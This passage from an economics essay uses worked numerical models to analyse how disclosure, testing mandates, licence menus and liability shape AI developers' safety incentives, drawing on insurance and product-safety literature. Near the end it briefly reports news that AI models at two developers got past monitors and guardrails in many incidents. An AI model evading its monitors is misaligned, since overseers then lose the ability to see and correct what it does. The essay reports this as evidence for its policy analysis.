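The high-risk customers end up with 68, the same as they would have if there were no low-risk customers. As Rothschild and Stiglitz point out, the presence of high-risk customers makes low-risk customers worse off without benefiting the high-risk ones. If the low-risk customers could prove their risk, they would buy full cover for 16, and nobody would be worse off.

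A less exact disclosure might do nothing. Suppose insurers learn each customer's sex, and both sexes include both types. In a model like this one, the menu already separates the types, and each policy's price reflects only the type that buys it. Farinha Luz, Gottardi and Moreira (2021), in *Risk Classification in Insurance Markets with Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that pricing by sex would then have no effect.

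Proof can hurt some customers when high-risk customers are rare. If one customer in ten is high-risk, insuring everyone fully costs 17.6 per customer and leaves each with 82.4, which even low-risk customers prefer to the menu. Rothschild and Stiglitz's model has no equilibrium in such cases, because a rival can always attract the low-risk customers away from a shared policy. In later versions of the model, insurers anticipate this, and low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones.

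*Transparency Aversion and Insurance Market Equilibria* (Gemmo, Browne and Gründl, 2017) uses one of these versions to study customers who can let an insurer monitor them, for instance through a device in their car, and who differ in how much they dislike this. If there is no subsidy, monitoring can make some customers better off and nobody worse off. If there is a subsidy, monitoring reduces or ends it, so customers who agree to monitoring gain at the expense of those who don't.

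### When proof leaves nobody worse off

Competing insurers pass the benefit of proof on to the customer, but a monopoly insurer does not have to. *Hard Evidence and Welfare in Adverse Selection Environments* (Pram, 2017) examines whether applicants can still benefit when the other party sets the terms. In Pram's model, the applicant first chooses what evidence to obtain, and this evidence can be incomplete but not false. The other party then sets its terms, and the applicant either accepts them or takes its *outside option*, what it gets by staying out.

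The working paper gives conditions under which an equilibrium with evidence makes some types better off and no type worse off than without evidence. The published version, *Disclosure, welfare and adverse selection* (Pram, 2021), shows that such an equilibrium exists if and only if the best terms without evidence exclude some types with whom gains were possible. In the working paper, this means that at least one excluded type would do better than its outside option if the other party could recognise the excluded types as a group.

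Pram illustrates the reasoning with a cinema that has 100 potential customers. Ten are students, of whom 5 would pay at most 8 for a ticket and 5 at most 9. Of the other 90, 45 would pay at most 10 and 45 at most 11. The best single price is 10, which earns 900, compared with 855 at a price of 9 and 495 at a price of 11, so no students come.

Now the students get identity cards. The cinema charges them 8, which brings in another 80, and the students who were willing to pay 9 are better off by 1 each. The cinema keeps the price for everyone else at 10, because it still earns 900 from them at that price and 495 at 11. Identifying the students does not change that comparison, since none of them were buying at either price.

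With 25 customers of each kind, the best single price is instead 8, and everyone comes. Once students have cards, the cinema still charges them 8 but raises the price for everyone else to 10, because it no longer has to keep that price low to attract students. The other customers lose 2 each, and no student gains.

Proof therefore does not harm other applicants if the people who use it would otherwise have stayed out, because the terms did not depend on them. Pram's result also requires either that the types that value a larger offer more do so consistently, or that the party setting the terms does not care which type it deals with. In an example where neither condition holds, proof helps a type that was left out but reduces another type's gain from 0.33 to 0.29.

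A customer left out of the market may not gain from being able to prove his risk. In the insurance example with equal groups, a monopoly insurer would sell full cover to high-risk customers for 36, the most they would pay, and sell nothing to low-risk ones. If a low-risk customer could prove his exact risk, the insurer would charge him 19, again the most he would pay. The insurer would earn 3 on the policy, and the customer would be no better off than without insurance.

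The students who would have paid 9 did better because their cards did not show they would pay that much. Pram shows that the same can happen in insurance. A monopoly insurer may not cover the customers with the lowest risks, and some of them can gain by proving they are in that group without proving exactly how low their risk is.

### Why partial proof can be better than full proof

In Pram's leading example, a monopolist sells a good that costs nothing to make. If buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the seller charges 0.5, and only half of the buyers purchase. Values below 0.5 can be divided into bands, from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.125 to 0.25 and so on. If buyers in these bands can prove which one they are in, the seller charges each band its lowest value, and everyone else still pays 0.5.

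| What buyers can prove | Buyers' average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Their band | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Their exact value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Partial and full disclosure create the same total gain, but with full disclosure the seller takes all of it. Either outcome can be an equilibrium if buyers can choose their evidence. A seller who expects exact proof will refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it, and buyers then have to supply it. Pram suggests a planner can prevent this by controlling which evidence is available. For example, a university issues cards that prove someone is a student but don't reveal how much that student would pay.

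Applicants in Pram's model choose whether to disclose. A mandate that covers only the student card would change nothing, because the cinema already knows that customers without cards are not students. A mandate to reveal exact values would produce the outcome in the last row of the table. Mandates also make applicants pay for reports that do not help them, a cost that the model leaves out because it treats evidence as free.

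Applicants keep part of the gain only if some of their information stays private, which is a reason to limit what a disclosure law demands even when trade secrets and security are not at stake. This reason is weaker if the regulator counts developers' profits as part of welfare, because it then has less incentive than a monopolist to use every additional fact against them.

### A licence for AI developers

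*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes ideas for future US federal legislation, including mandatory testing before release. The licence in this example is also hypothetical.

A safe developer gains 6 from releasing its model, before the cost of safeguards, and the model harms nobody. A risky developer gains 20, but its model harms outsiders by an amount that depends on the safeguards.

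| Safeguards | Cost to a developer | Harm from a risky model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 100 |
| Moderate | 5 | 10 |
| Strict | 8 | 1 |

Without proof, the regulator has to require the same safeguards from safe and risky developers. With one developer of each type, requiring strict safeguards gives the highest welfare, but the safe developer stays out because strict safeguards would cost it 8. If the safe developer can prove that its model is safe, the regulator can admit it with basic safeguards, which cost 2.

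With nine safe developers and one risky one, strict safeguards would keep out too many good models. The best uniform licence therefore requires moderate safeguards, and all ten developers accept it.

| Developers | Licence | Each safe developer's profit | Risky developer's profit | Harm to outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 safe, 1 risky | Strict for all | 0 (stays out) | 12 | 1 | 11 |
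| 1 safe, 1 risky | Basic with proof, strict without | 4 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
| 9 safe, 1 risky | Moderate for all | 1 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 safe, 1 risky | Basic with proof, strict without | 4 | 12 | 1 | 47 |

Proof makes nobody worse off in the first market, but in the second the risky developer loses 3, because the regulator no longer has to treat it leniently to keep the safe developers in the market. Welfare still rises by much more in the second market, partly because outsiders are harmed less. Pram's test, whether any applicant loses, is therefore too strict for an AI law.

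Losses to safe developers that cannot prove their safety are more troubling. Suppose three of the nine have no staff to run the tests. The regulator then sees four developers without proof, one of them risky, and strict safeguards are again the best choice for that group. The three leave the market, although they would have stayed under moderate safeguards. Welfare is still 35, above 14, but a public testing service that cost less than 12 in total would be worth having.

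The example also assumes that proof of safety is reliable. If a "safe" model still caused outsiders harm of more than 4, admitting it with basic safeguards would reduce welfare.

### Losing insurance against being high-risk

Someone who does not yet know his own risk also has reason to be wary of disclosure, because he may turn out to be high-risk and have to pay the higher premium. A shared premium insures him against this, and accurate pricing removes that insurance. The table illustrates the loss for the same customers as before, with equal groups, by giving the certain wealth that would make each person equally well off.

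| Arrangement | Low-risk customer | High-risk customer | Someone who does not yet know his type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive menu without proof | 82.0 | 68 | 74.9 |
| Full cover at a fair premium for each type | 84 | 68 | 75.8 |
| Compulsory full cover at a shared premium of 24 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

Here disclosure is better than the menu because low-risk customers get more cover. For someone who does not know their risk type, a compulsory shared policy is slightly better still. It must be compulsory because low-risk customers would rather go uninsured, which is worth 81 to them.

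Real premiums may vary enough to reverse the first comparison. Farinha Luz and colleagues describe a study by Handel, Hendel and Whinston, who used data from a large employer to simulate pricing by health. In the simulation, people bought more cover, but over a lifetime starting at 25, uncertainty about future premiums harmed them more than the extra cover helped. Pram notes that a 2008 US law bars health insurers from denying cover or charging more because of a genetic predisposition to disease.

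Farinha Luz and colleagues also ask when a public signal about risk helps customers who already know their own type. In their model, customers differ in both the risk they face and their aversion to it, so different types sometimes buy the same policy and a new signal can change its price. When differences in risk aversion are small, they find that the signal helps every type on average under every mix of customers if and only if it is monotone. A signal with two values, good and bad, is monotone if the probability of the bad value moves in one direction as risk rises.

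A count of reported AI incidents could fail this condition. A careful developer may report more incidents than a careless one because it looks for them, while a dangerous developer may report the most. An insurer that treated every report as a sign of higher risk would then charge some careful developers too much.

Losing insurance against turning out to be high-risk probably matters less for AI developers than for households, because investors can spread their money over several companies. It could still matter for a small developer with a single product, which might not survive an unexpectedly strict classification.

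### When the insurer knows more than the customer

Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2023), in *Inverse selection*, consider an insurer that has learned from large amounts of data how personal traits relate to risk. Customers know their own traits but not what these imply about their risk. The insurer would like to charge different prices, but customers could infer some of what it knows from a menu of many policies, so it offers only a few.

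If the law forces this insurer to publish its statistics, customers gain less than the insurer loses, so total surplus falls. The earlier insurance numbers help to explain why. Suppose half of the customers have a trait, and nobody outside the insurer knows whether it raises or lowers risk. All customers then believe the probability of a loss is 0.375 and will pay up to 27.75 for full cover. Providing this cover costs the insurer an average of 24 per customer, so it sells to everybody and earns 3.75 on each.

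Once the statistics are public, customers know whether they are high-risk or low-risk, but the insurer cannot see who has the trait. Like the monopolist above, it now sells only to the high-risk customers, for 36. Its profit falls to 2 per customer, averaged over both groups, because the low-risk customers no longer have insurance. The customers gain nothing in this simple version, unlike in Brunnermeier and colleagues' model.

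An AI developer can be in a similar position to this insurer. It may know how often its model fails at different tasks, while each business customer knows only which tasks it plans to use the model for. Publishing the failure rates would help customers negotiate, but the developer might stop offering terms that suit customers with low-risk uses. However, the insurance model leaves out third parties, and published failure rates could also prevent harm to them.

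### Paperwork or a menu

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a commentary for the Wall Street Journal, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer sees asymmetric information as the basic problem in AI regulation. A regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and a developer that knows this behaves strategically. Fryer reports that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit more often than people alone did, because the legal exposure was not worth it. If he is right, the law has led good types to take their outside option. However, he gives no figures, and the legal exposure comes from rules on hiring, not from a duty to disclose.

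Disclosure mandates can fail for the same reason. If a safe developer and a risky one can file the same safety documents at the same cost, the regulator can't use the filings to tell them apart. A menu of options might do better, but only if safe and risky developers value the options differently. In the licence example, a choice between basic and strict safeguards would fail because every developer would pick the cheaper ones.

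A deposit solves this. Suppose a developer can choose strict safeguards at a cost of 8, or basic safeguards at a cost of 2 plus a deposit of 100 that it forfeits if its model causes a serious incident. With basic safeguards, the probability of an incident is 1% for a safe model and 20% for a risky one. The safe developer expects the second option to cost 2 + 1 = 3, so it enters the market. The risky developer expects it to cost 2 + 20 = 22, so it chooses strict safeguards. Any deposit between 30 and 400 leads the two developers to choose different options without either having to prove anything.

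The regulator still has to find out about incidents and trace them to the right model, so this menu relies on a disclosure rule or something like it. It also works only if developers know their own risk. A risky developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would choose the deposit, and society would bear the harm.

### What a menu of licences can achieve

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a menu of licences can keep out every provider that breaks a requirement without keeping out any that meet it. In their setup, the regulator sees only a model's test results. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much the provider may earn for each possible test result.

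For example, the fee might be 9, and the licence might let a provider earn 10 if its model passes one randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A provider expects to earn more than the fee only if its model fails less than 10% of the time, so only providers with such models enter. The regulator does not need to know anyone's failure rate in advance, because providers use what they know about their own models to decide whether to enter.

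Two requirements are harder to combine. Suppose a test can end in a pass, a cyber failure or a biological failure, and the rules require each kind of failure to occur less than 10% of the time. Model A has cyber failures 18% of the time and no biological ones, while model B has the reverse. Both models break the rules, but a provider that sends half of its requests to each complies, because each kind of failure then occurs 9% of the time.

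No menu can exclude A and B but admit this mixture. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B can cover the fee, the mixture can't either, and nor can a single model whose failure rates are both 9%. The regulator must either admit some providers it wants to exclude or exclude some that meet the rules.

Singh and colleagues prove that this is the general obstacle. A menu that sorts providers perfectly exists if and only if the set of test-result distributions that break the requirement is closed and convex. The set is convex if any mixture of two distributions that break the requirement also breaks it, and closed if it includes its own boundary. A checklist typically fails this condition, because failing any one item breaks the rules.

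A regulator can fix the problem by setting a stricter rule than it wants. In the example, it could require the two failure rates to add up to less than 10%. The earlier licence already does this if either kind of failure counts as a fail. This rule excludes A, B and their mixture, but it also excludes a model with a 6% rate of each kind of failure, which meets both original limits.

These results support menus for a requirement that tests can measure with one score, but most concerns about an advanced model do not fit into a single score. The theory also assumes that providers respond rationally to expected earnings and that the tests represent the conditions the regulator cares about. Rare disasters are especially hard to test for, because a model that fails once in a million uses has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. Singh and colleagues' experiments cover fairness and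 reliance on misleading features of the data, where failures are common enough to measure.

### Disclosure as a way to price risk

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for standardised disclosure. If all developers report the same items in the same form, insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors can compare them. An insurer could charge less for a well-tested model, refuse to cover a badly protected one, or exclude particular uses. Developers would then have a financial reason to reduce risk and less reason to understate it.

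A document that does not by itself separate safe developers from risky ones may do so once an auditor has checked it and an insurer has compared it with past losses. The insurer could then use it to decide what terms to offer, even if the document looks useless to a regulator. Tomei and colleagues point to cyber insurance, where insurers reduce premiums for good security and turn away companies whose security is inadequate. Owners of commercial property responded to rising premiums by making improvements such as new roofs.

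A property insurer can inspect a roof and consult long records of storm damage, but AI insurers can't yet do the equivalent. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are opaque, which makes their weaknesses hard to assess. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track harms from AI, which could give insurers some of the loss data they need.

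Other obstacles would remain even with good data. Many products rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and an insurer cannot spread that risk across its customers in the usual way. The law on who pays for harm from AI is also unsettled. An insurer prices only the losses its customer would have to bear, so a developer that escapes liability for harm to outsiders would get a low premium however dangerous its model was.

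## Developers who decide how much to test

A menu of licences works only if developers know how risky their own models are. They find out by testing, and a developer that must report bad results may test less to avoid finding them. A disclosure rule can then leave the regulator with less information than it had before.

### What firms learn under each rule

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can choose whether to learn about the risks of their products. Each firm makes a different product, which causes its buyer an average harm of $h$. The firm doesn't know $h$ at first, but it can pay for a test that reveals it and then prove the result to buyers. The test costs some firms more than others. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether its maker has tested it. They pay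 less for a product they expect to be more harmful, so the firm's profit $\pi$ falls as expected harm rises.

If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests its product has to publish the result. Buyers infer that a silent firm has not tested, and they assume its product causes the average harm, $E(h)$. The value of a test to the firm is therefore

$$E[\pi(h)] - \pi(E(h)),$$

its average profit when buyers know the harm minus its profit when they assume the average. This is positive because a firm that knows the harm can adjust its price. Firms test if the cost is below this value.

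If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and keeps a bad one to itself. Buyers know that some silent firms are hiding something, so they assume a silent firm's product causes harm $z$, which is above average. A firm publishes its result only if the harm is below $z$, and a test is worth

$$\int_0^{z} [\pi(h) - \pi(z)]\, f(h)\, dh,$$

where $f(h)$ describes how common each level of harm is. The firm gains whenever the result is better than $z$ and, apart from the cost of the test, loses nothing when it is worse.

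Disclosure unravelling stops at $z$ because a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm that never tested, whose product is only average.

Firms gain more from testing when disclosure is voluntary, partly because they can conceal bad results and partly because buyers are more suspicious of firms that publish nothing. More firms may therefore test. But buyers do not see the bad results, and they are too wary of firms that published nothing because they had not tested. Voluntary disclosure can therefore raise or lower welfare overall.

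### Why either rule can be better

Polinsky and Shavell show this with two numerical examples. Nine out of ten buyers value a product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7. The product costs nothing to make and causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the other half. Profit and welfare figures are averages per potential buyer.

| Share of products with harm of 4 | Disclosure | Value of a test to a firm | Firms that test | Welfare |
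|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory | 0.22 | Those with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 80% | Voluntary | 0.53 | Those with cheap tests | 0.70 |
| 25% | Mandatory | 0.175 | None | 0.15 |
| 25% | Voluntary | 0.218 | Those with cheap tests | 0.163 |

When most products cause the lower harm, the same firms test under both rules, so voluntary disclosure produces no extra information and only lets firms hide bad results. A firm that has found harm of 6 stays silent and sells to everyone at 0.33. For nine tenths of its customers, the product is worth 5 and causes harm of 6.

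When most products cause the higher harm, a mandate to publish test results stops all testing. An untested product has an expected harm of 5.5, so only buyers who value it at 7 will buy it, and the firm earns 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If the firm tests and has to publish, it earns 1 with a good result and 0.1 with a bad one, for an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The gain of 0.175 is less than the testing cost of 0.2. If the firm can withhold a bad result, the gain rises to 0.218, and firms with cheap tests will test.

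Concealment also does no harm in this second market. The only people who buy from a silent firm value the product at 7, so it is worth having even if it causes 6 of harm. Concealment would be much less likely to be harmless for a dangerous AI model, because a concealed fault could hurt people who never bought the model.

Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They point out that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should require disclosure. It lacks that control because it cannot see what a test would cost each firm.

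The state must also be able to enforce a mandate against a firm that denies having tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has a result, because it can demand documents and compel testimony. If it could not, firms with bad results would claim to have none, and disclosure would in effect be voluntary.

### An example with an AI developer

In a hypothetical example, releasing a model earns its developer 20. The model has a 0.2 probability of having a fault that would cost the developer 20 and other people 50. A test costs 1 and always reveals the fault if there is one. A repair costs 2, removes the developer's loss and cuts the loss to others from 50 to 10.

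With no duty to report, the developer earns 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16 on average if it releases the model untested. It earns 20 − 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 18.6 on average if it tests the model and repairs any fault, so it chooses to test. Other people then lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, and welfare is 16.6.

Now the developer has to report any test results, and the regulator blocks every model with a reported fault, even after a repair. Testing earns the developer 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15, less than the 16 it expects from releasing the model untested, so it does not test. Other people lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, and welfare falls to 6.

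If the law also requires the test, the developer earns 15, no faulty model reaches the public, and welfare is 15. If the regulator instead allows release after a repair, the developer tests voluntarily and welfare returns to 16.6.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | Developer's profit | Loss to others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Yes | 18.6 | 2 | 16.6 |
| Report results; faulty models blocked | No | 16 | 10 | 6 |
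| Test and report; faulty models blocked | Yes | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Report results; release allowed after repair | Yes | 18.6 | 2 | 16.6 |

The developer tests voluntarily only because it would lose a good deal from a fault. If that loss were below 7, it would not test even without a duty to report, so the duty would not discourage any tests. If the loss were above 25, it would test even though the regulator might block the release, and the duty would reduce welfare only from 16.6 to 15. The duty stops the developer from testing when the loss is between 7 and 25, because that is enough to make testing worthwhile without the duty but too little to justify risking the release.

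The fall to 6 also depends on the regulator's response. A repaired model is worth releasing because it earns 20, costs 2 to repair and harms others by 10, for a net gain of 8. Blocking it loses this gain a fifth of the time, so welfare under compulsory testing is 1.6 lower than in the best row of the table.

A duty to report can discourage testing even when the regulator does not overreact. Suppose the repair reduced the loss to others only to 30. Without the duty, the developer would still test, repair and release, and welfare would be 18.6 − 0.2 × 30 = 12.6. With the duty, the regulator would be right to block a repaired model, because releasing it would do net harm of 12. Anticipating this, the developer would skip the test, and welfare would again be 6. Compulsory testing would raise it to 15.

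The regulator could also threaten to block any untested model. But an untested model still yields 6 on average, so a regulator that judged each model on its merits would approve it. The threat works only if the regulator is committed to carrying it out, which amounts to compulsory testing.

In the last row of the table, the report adds nothing to welfare, which is the same as with no duty at all. The report becomes useful if it lets the regulator require something the developer would not have done anyway. Suppose a more thorough repair costs 5 and removes all harm to others. The developer would choose the cheaper repair, but a regulator that knew about the fault could insist on the thorough one. The developer would still test, because it would expect 20 − 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 18, and welfare would also be 18. The developer would do better by not testing only if the required repair cost more than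 15.

### Making tests compulsory

Compulsory testing stops developers from avoiding bad news, but society then pays for every test, including those that change nothing. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) working paper, shows that the benefit may or may not be worth the cost.

In his example, firms can use an ordinary production process or a better one. With his figures multiplied by 64 to avoid fractions, the better process makes the average product worth 16 more and costs 1 more. A test costs 13 and is inconclusive a quarter of the time. The best outcome would be for every firm to use the better process and none to test, for a gain of 15. However, buyers cannot see which process a firm used, so a firm that used the better one without testing would pay 1 more and get no higher price. If it also tested, it could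 expect its price to rise by 12, less than the combined cost of 14, so without a mandate no firm uses the better process or tests.

Once all firms have to test, they pay the 13 for a test whether or not they improve the product. Improving it costs only 1 more and raises the expected price by 12, so they all improve it. Welfare rises by 16 − 1 − 13 = 2. If a test cost 16 instead, firms would respond the same way, but the mandate would lower welfare by 1.

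In Golding's model, testing raises welfare only by leading to better products. If firms cannot change their production process and buyers do not mind risk, testing is pure waste, because every product sells anyway and the results affect only its price. Firms may still test. On the scale used here, a firm that tests when no other firm does expects to gain 8 before paying for the test, and a firm that refuses when all the others test loses 32, because buyers assume the worst about it. If a test costs between 8 and 32, there are two possible equilibria, one in which every firm tests and one in which none does, and welfare is higher when none does.

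The two models imply opposite dangers because in Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers use test results to decide whether to buy at all. Mandatory testing of an AI model is likewise more valuable if the result could lead the developer to repair the AI model or keep it off the market.

Lawmakers also have to choose which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test how their products resisted a flame but not whether the smoke was toxic. A firm still decides whether to run the tests that aren't required, and a duty to report the results could discourage it from running them. Even for a required test, a developer with several sets of results might report only the best, much as a bank can choose which risk model to show its supervisor.

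### Making the developer pay for harm

A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test even without a reporting rule. Whether this makes a disclosure mandate unnecessary depends on the type of liability.

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers know they will receive full compensation, so they do not care how risky the product is, and published test results do not affect demand. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure are therefore equivalent. Risk still affects what people buy, because a firm that discovers a danger expects to pay more compensation and raises its price.

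Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. The courts in the model set the right standard, and every firm meets it because that is cheaper than paying for the harm. Firms therefore owe nothing, and buyers bear any remaining harm. Because buyers then care about risk, firms have a reason to hide bad results, and either disclosure rule can be better.

If customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, the equivalence under strict liability no longer holds exactly. A firm may then want to publish even bad results so that its customers use the product more carefully. For example, an AI developer liable for medical errors would have a reason to tell hospitals which tasks its model does badly.

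In the AI developer example, strict liability makes the developer's profit equal to welfare, so no regulator would need to see the test results. The developer would earn 20 − 0.2 × (20 + 50) = 6 by releasing the model untested and 16.6 by testing and repairing it, so it would test. It would also choose the thorough repair at a cost of 5 if one were available, and it would hold back a model that would still cause harm of 30 after a repair.

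This assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it has only the 20 it earns from the release. An unrepaired fault would wipe this out and leave nothing for the other victims, so the developer would again expect 16 from releasing the model untested. It would test only if the test cost less than 1.6, although the test is worth up to 11.6 to society. Victims also have to trace the harm to the model and win in court.

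In practice, negligence law may discourage testing in a way that Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out. Courts do not know in advance how much care a developer should have taken, and a record that the developer found a fault and released the model anyway would be damaging evidence. A developer that never ran the test has no such record. Golding suggests that a liability rule could discourage testing, but his model does not include one. Not testing would offer less protection if courts treated it as negligence.

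### Developers who underestimate the risk

Liability also has little effect on a developer that does not expect its model to cause harm. In the example, a developer that is fully liable for harm will test only if it believes the probability of a fault is above 1.7%. If it believes the probability is 1% when the true probability is 20%, it releases the model untested, and welfare is 6.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study how to regulate developers whose beliefs are private information. In their model, a developer can release an AI system in two periods. People who use the system can harm everyone else, and this harm grows with the number of users. Nobody knows at first how large the harm is, but the developer expects it to be smaller than society does. A limited release in the first period, which they call a beta test, may reveal more about the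 harm, and is more likely to do so when more people take part.

Making the developer pay for the actual damage would work perfectly if the developer and society had the same expectations. But an optimistic developer expects to pay less than society expects it to, so it runs too large a trial and may release a system that society would hold back.

The regulator could instead tax the release in advance, using its own estimate of the harm and a correction for the developer's optimism. But the more optimistic a developer is, the more it should pay, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A single tax rate would not solve this, because some developers would then run trials that are too large and others would run trials that are too small.

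Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can get the best result by limiting use. It allows a release immediately if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it caps the number of users in a trial, then approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because even the most pessimistic developer in the model wants to run a trial at least as large as the cap. The policy also works when developers cannot pay for large damages.

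The ideal number of people in the trial is

$$\mu = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$, the size at which the trial is certain to produce information. $N$ is the population, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the size of the trial. $\Lambda$ compares the benefit of the information with the cost of exposing one more person to the system before its risks are known.

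With hypothetical values of one million for $N$, 100,000 for $\kappa$, 0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\Lambda$, the trial should have 25,000 users, which gives it a 50% chance of producing information. A developer that put $\Lambda$ at 0.2 would want the full 100,000 users. Doubling $\Lambda$ quadruples the trial's size, so a moderate difference in beliefs can cause a large disagreement about how many people to expose.

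Financial regulators already use limited trials. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a scheme that lets firms test new products on small groups of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach.

However, their model assumes that everyone sees the results of the trial. A developer therefore cannot hide a bad outcome or present it as a good one, and the regulator does not have to verify what the developer reports. In practice, a trial requirement would also need a disclosure rule, and probably inspectors.

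The model also assumes that the regulator can undo a release. This is realistic for a system that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one that people have downloaded. The model's measure of the outcome is based on society's beliefs, so if those are too pessimistic, the regulator will delay or block useful systems.

### Evidence from AI developers

It is not clear whether reporting duties have discouraged AI developers from testing. A limited search found no study of whether these duties, or the risk of lawsuits, had changed what developers test or write down. The duties are new and incomplete, so there has been little to study. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a US company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if, for instance, the behaviour has not harmed consumers or exposed their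 data.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear to be testing their models more. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that they are expanding their in-house evaluations and attributes this mainly to the models' growing capabilities. The companies might have expanded their testing even more without reporting duties, so this doesn't show that the duties have no effect.

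If a company tested less after a disclosure law took effect, the reduction would be just as hard to interpret, because competition could be the reason. Antena 3's *Profitul devine mai important decât siguranța pentru companiile din domeniul AI* reports that current and former employees of AI companies told CNBC in 2025 that pressure to release products quickly had made testing less rigorous.

Developers know more than they publish. *Rest assured* (Mother Jones, 2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors and guardrails, and that most of the results were not public. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's account of voluntary disclosure likewise test and keep some of the results to themselves. But those firms publish only favourable results, whereas OpenAI had just published six cases of unexpected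 or concerning behaviour.

Outside evaluations involve a similar trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews by outsiders working inside a developer, suggests that developers may be more willing to host them if the findings stay confidential. The public could not then judge the review, and developers would face no public pressure to fix the problems found. Another option in the paper is to give the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report.

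Developers seem to care about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The dispute is about publishing findings, so it does not show that either company tested less.

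Social media companies provide more evidence about legal exposure. In a 2020 Meta research project, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. US school districts allege in court filings that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings, according to Carrier Management (2025). If this is right, a company may stop researching harms even when no law requires it to report them. Polinsky and Shavell's firms can safely hide a bad result, but a real company has to worry that a leak or court order will reveal it.

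In a separate ruling, a judge found that Meta's lawyers, in their advice about research on harm to teenagers, appeared to be trying to cover up or alter information. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* also quotes Meta's reply that the discussions were routine and that nobody deleted or destroyed any findings.

The incentive to avoid written evidence may have grown since then. Twice in one week in March 2026, juries found social media companies liable for harm involving children, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), although appeals were likely. Eberly, in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, writes that internal records were important in the cases against Meta and that this could matter for AI companies too. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* reports that OpenAI, Google and Character.AI already face lawsuits that test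 the same argument, that the product itself is defective.

A company can also keep doing research but give regulators a more favourable picture than its findings support. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal Meta and TikTok documents that emerged in US lawsuits with the companies' risk disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act. It found a consistent gap between their public safety claims and their internal data. This suggests that regulators should worry about inaccurate reports as well as missing tests. But the documents cover only research that the companies did and wrote down, so they cannot show how many studies the companies decided not to run.

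## Banks that choose which risk model to show their supervisor

Bank supervision is the closest older parallel to AI disclosure laws. Large banks build their own models of how risky their loans are and report the estimates to a supervisor, which uses them to set each bank's capital requirement. *Capital* is money from shareholders rather than lenders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks find capital expensive, so they save money by reporting low risk, which reduces the amount they need. AI developers are in much the same position when they design their own models' tests and report the results to a regulator that could delay a release or demand costly safeguards.

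Supervisors rely on banks' models because banks know their borrowers better and need accurate estimates for their own lending. But a bank can use its best model for its own decisions and show the supervisor one that makes it look less risky.

### When a supervisor should not look too closely

Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, ask whether a supervisor should look for the risk models a bank withholds, even if looking costs nothing. In their setup, a bank can build several risk models and choose which ones to reveal. The supervisor announces in advance how closely it will monitor the bank, which determines the supervisor's chance of discovering the rest. It then permits or bans a risky investment based on what it has seen.

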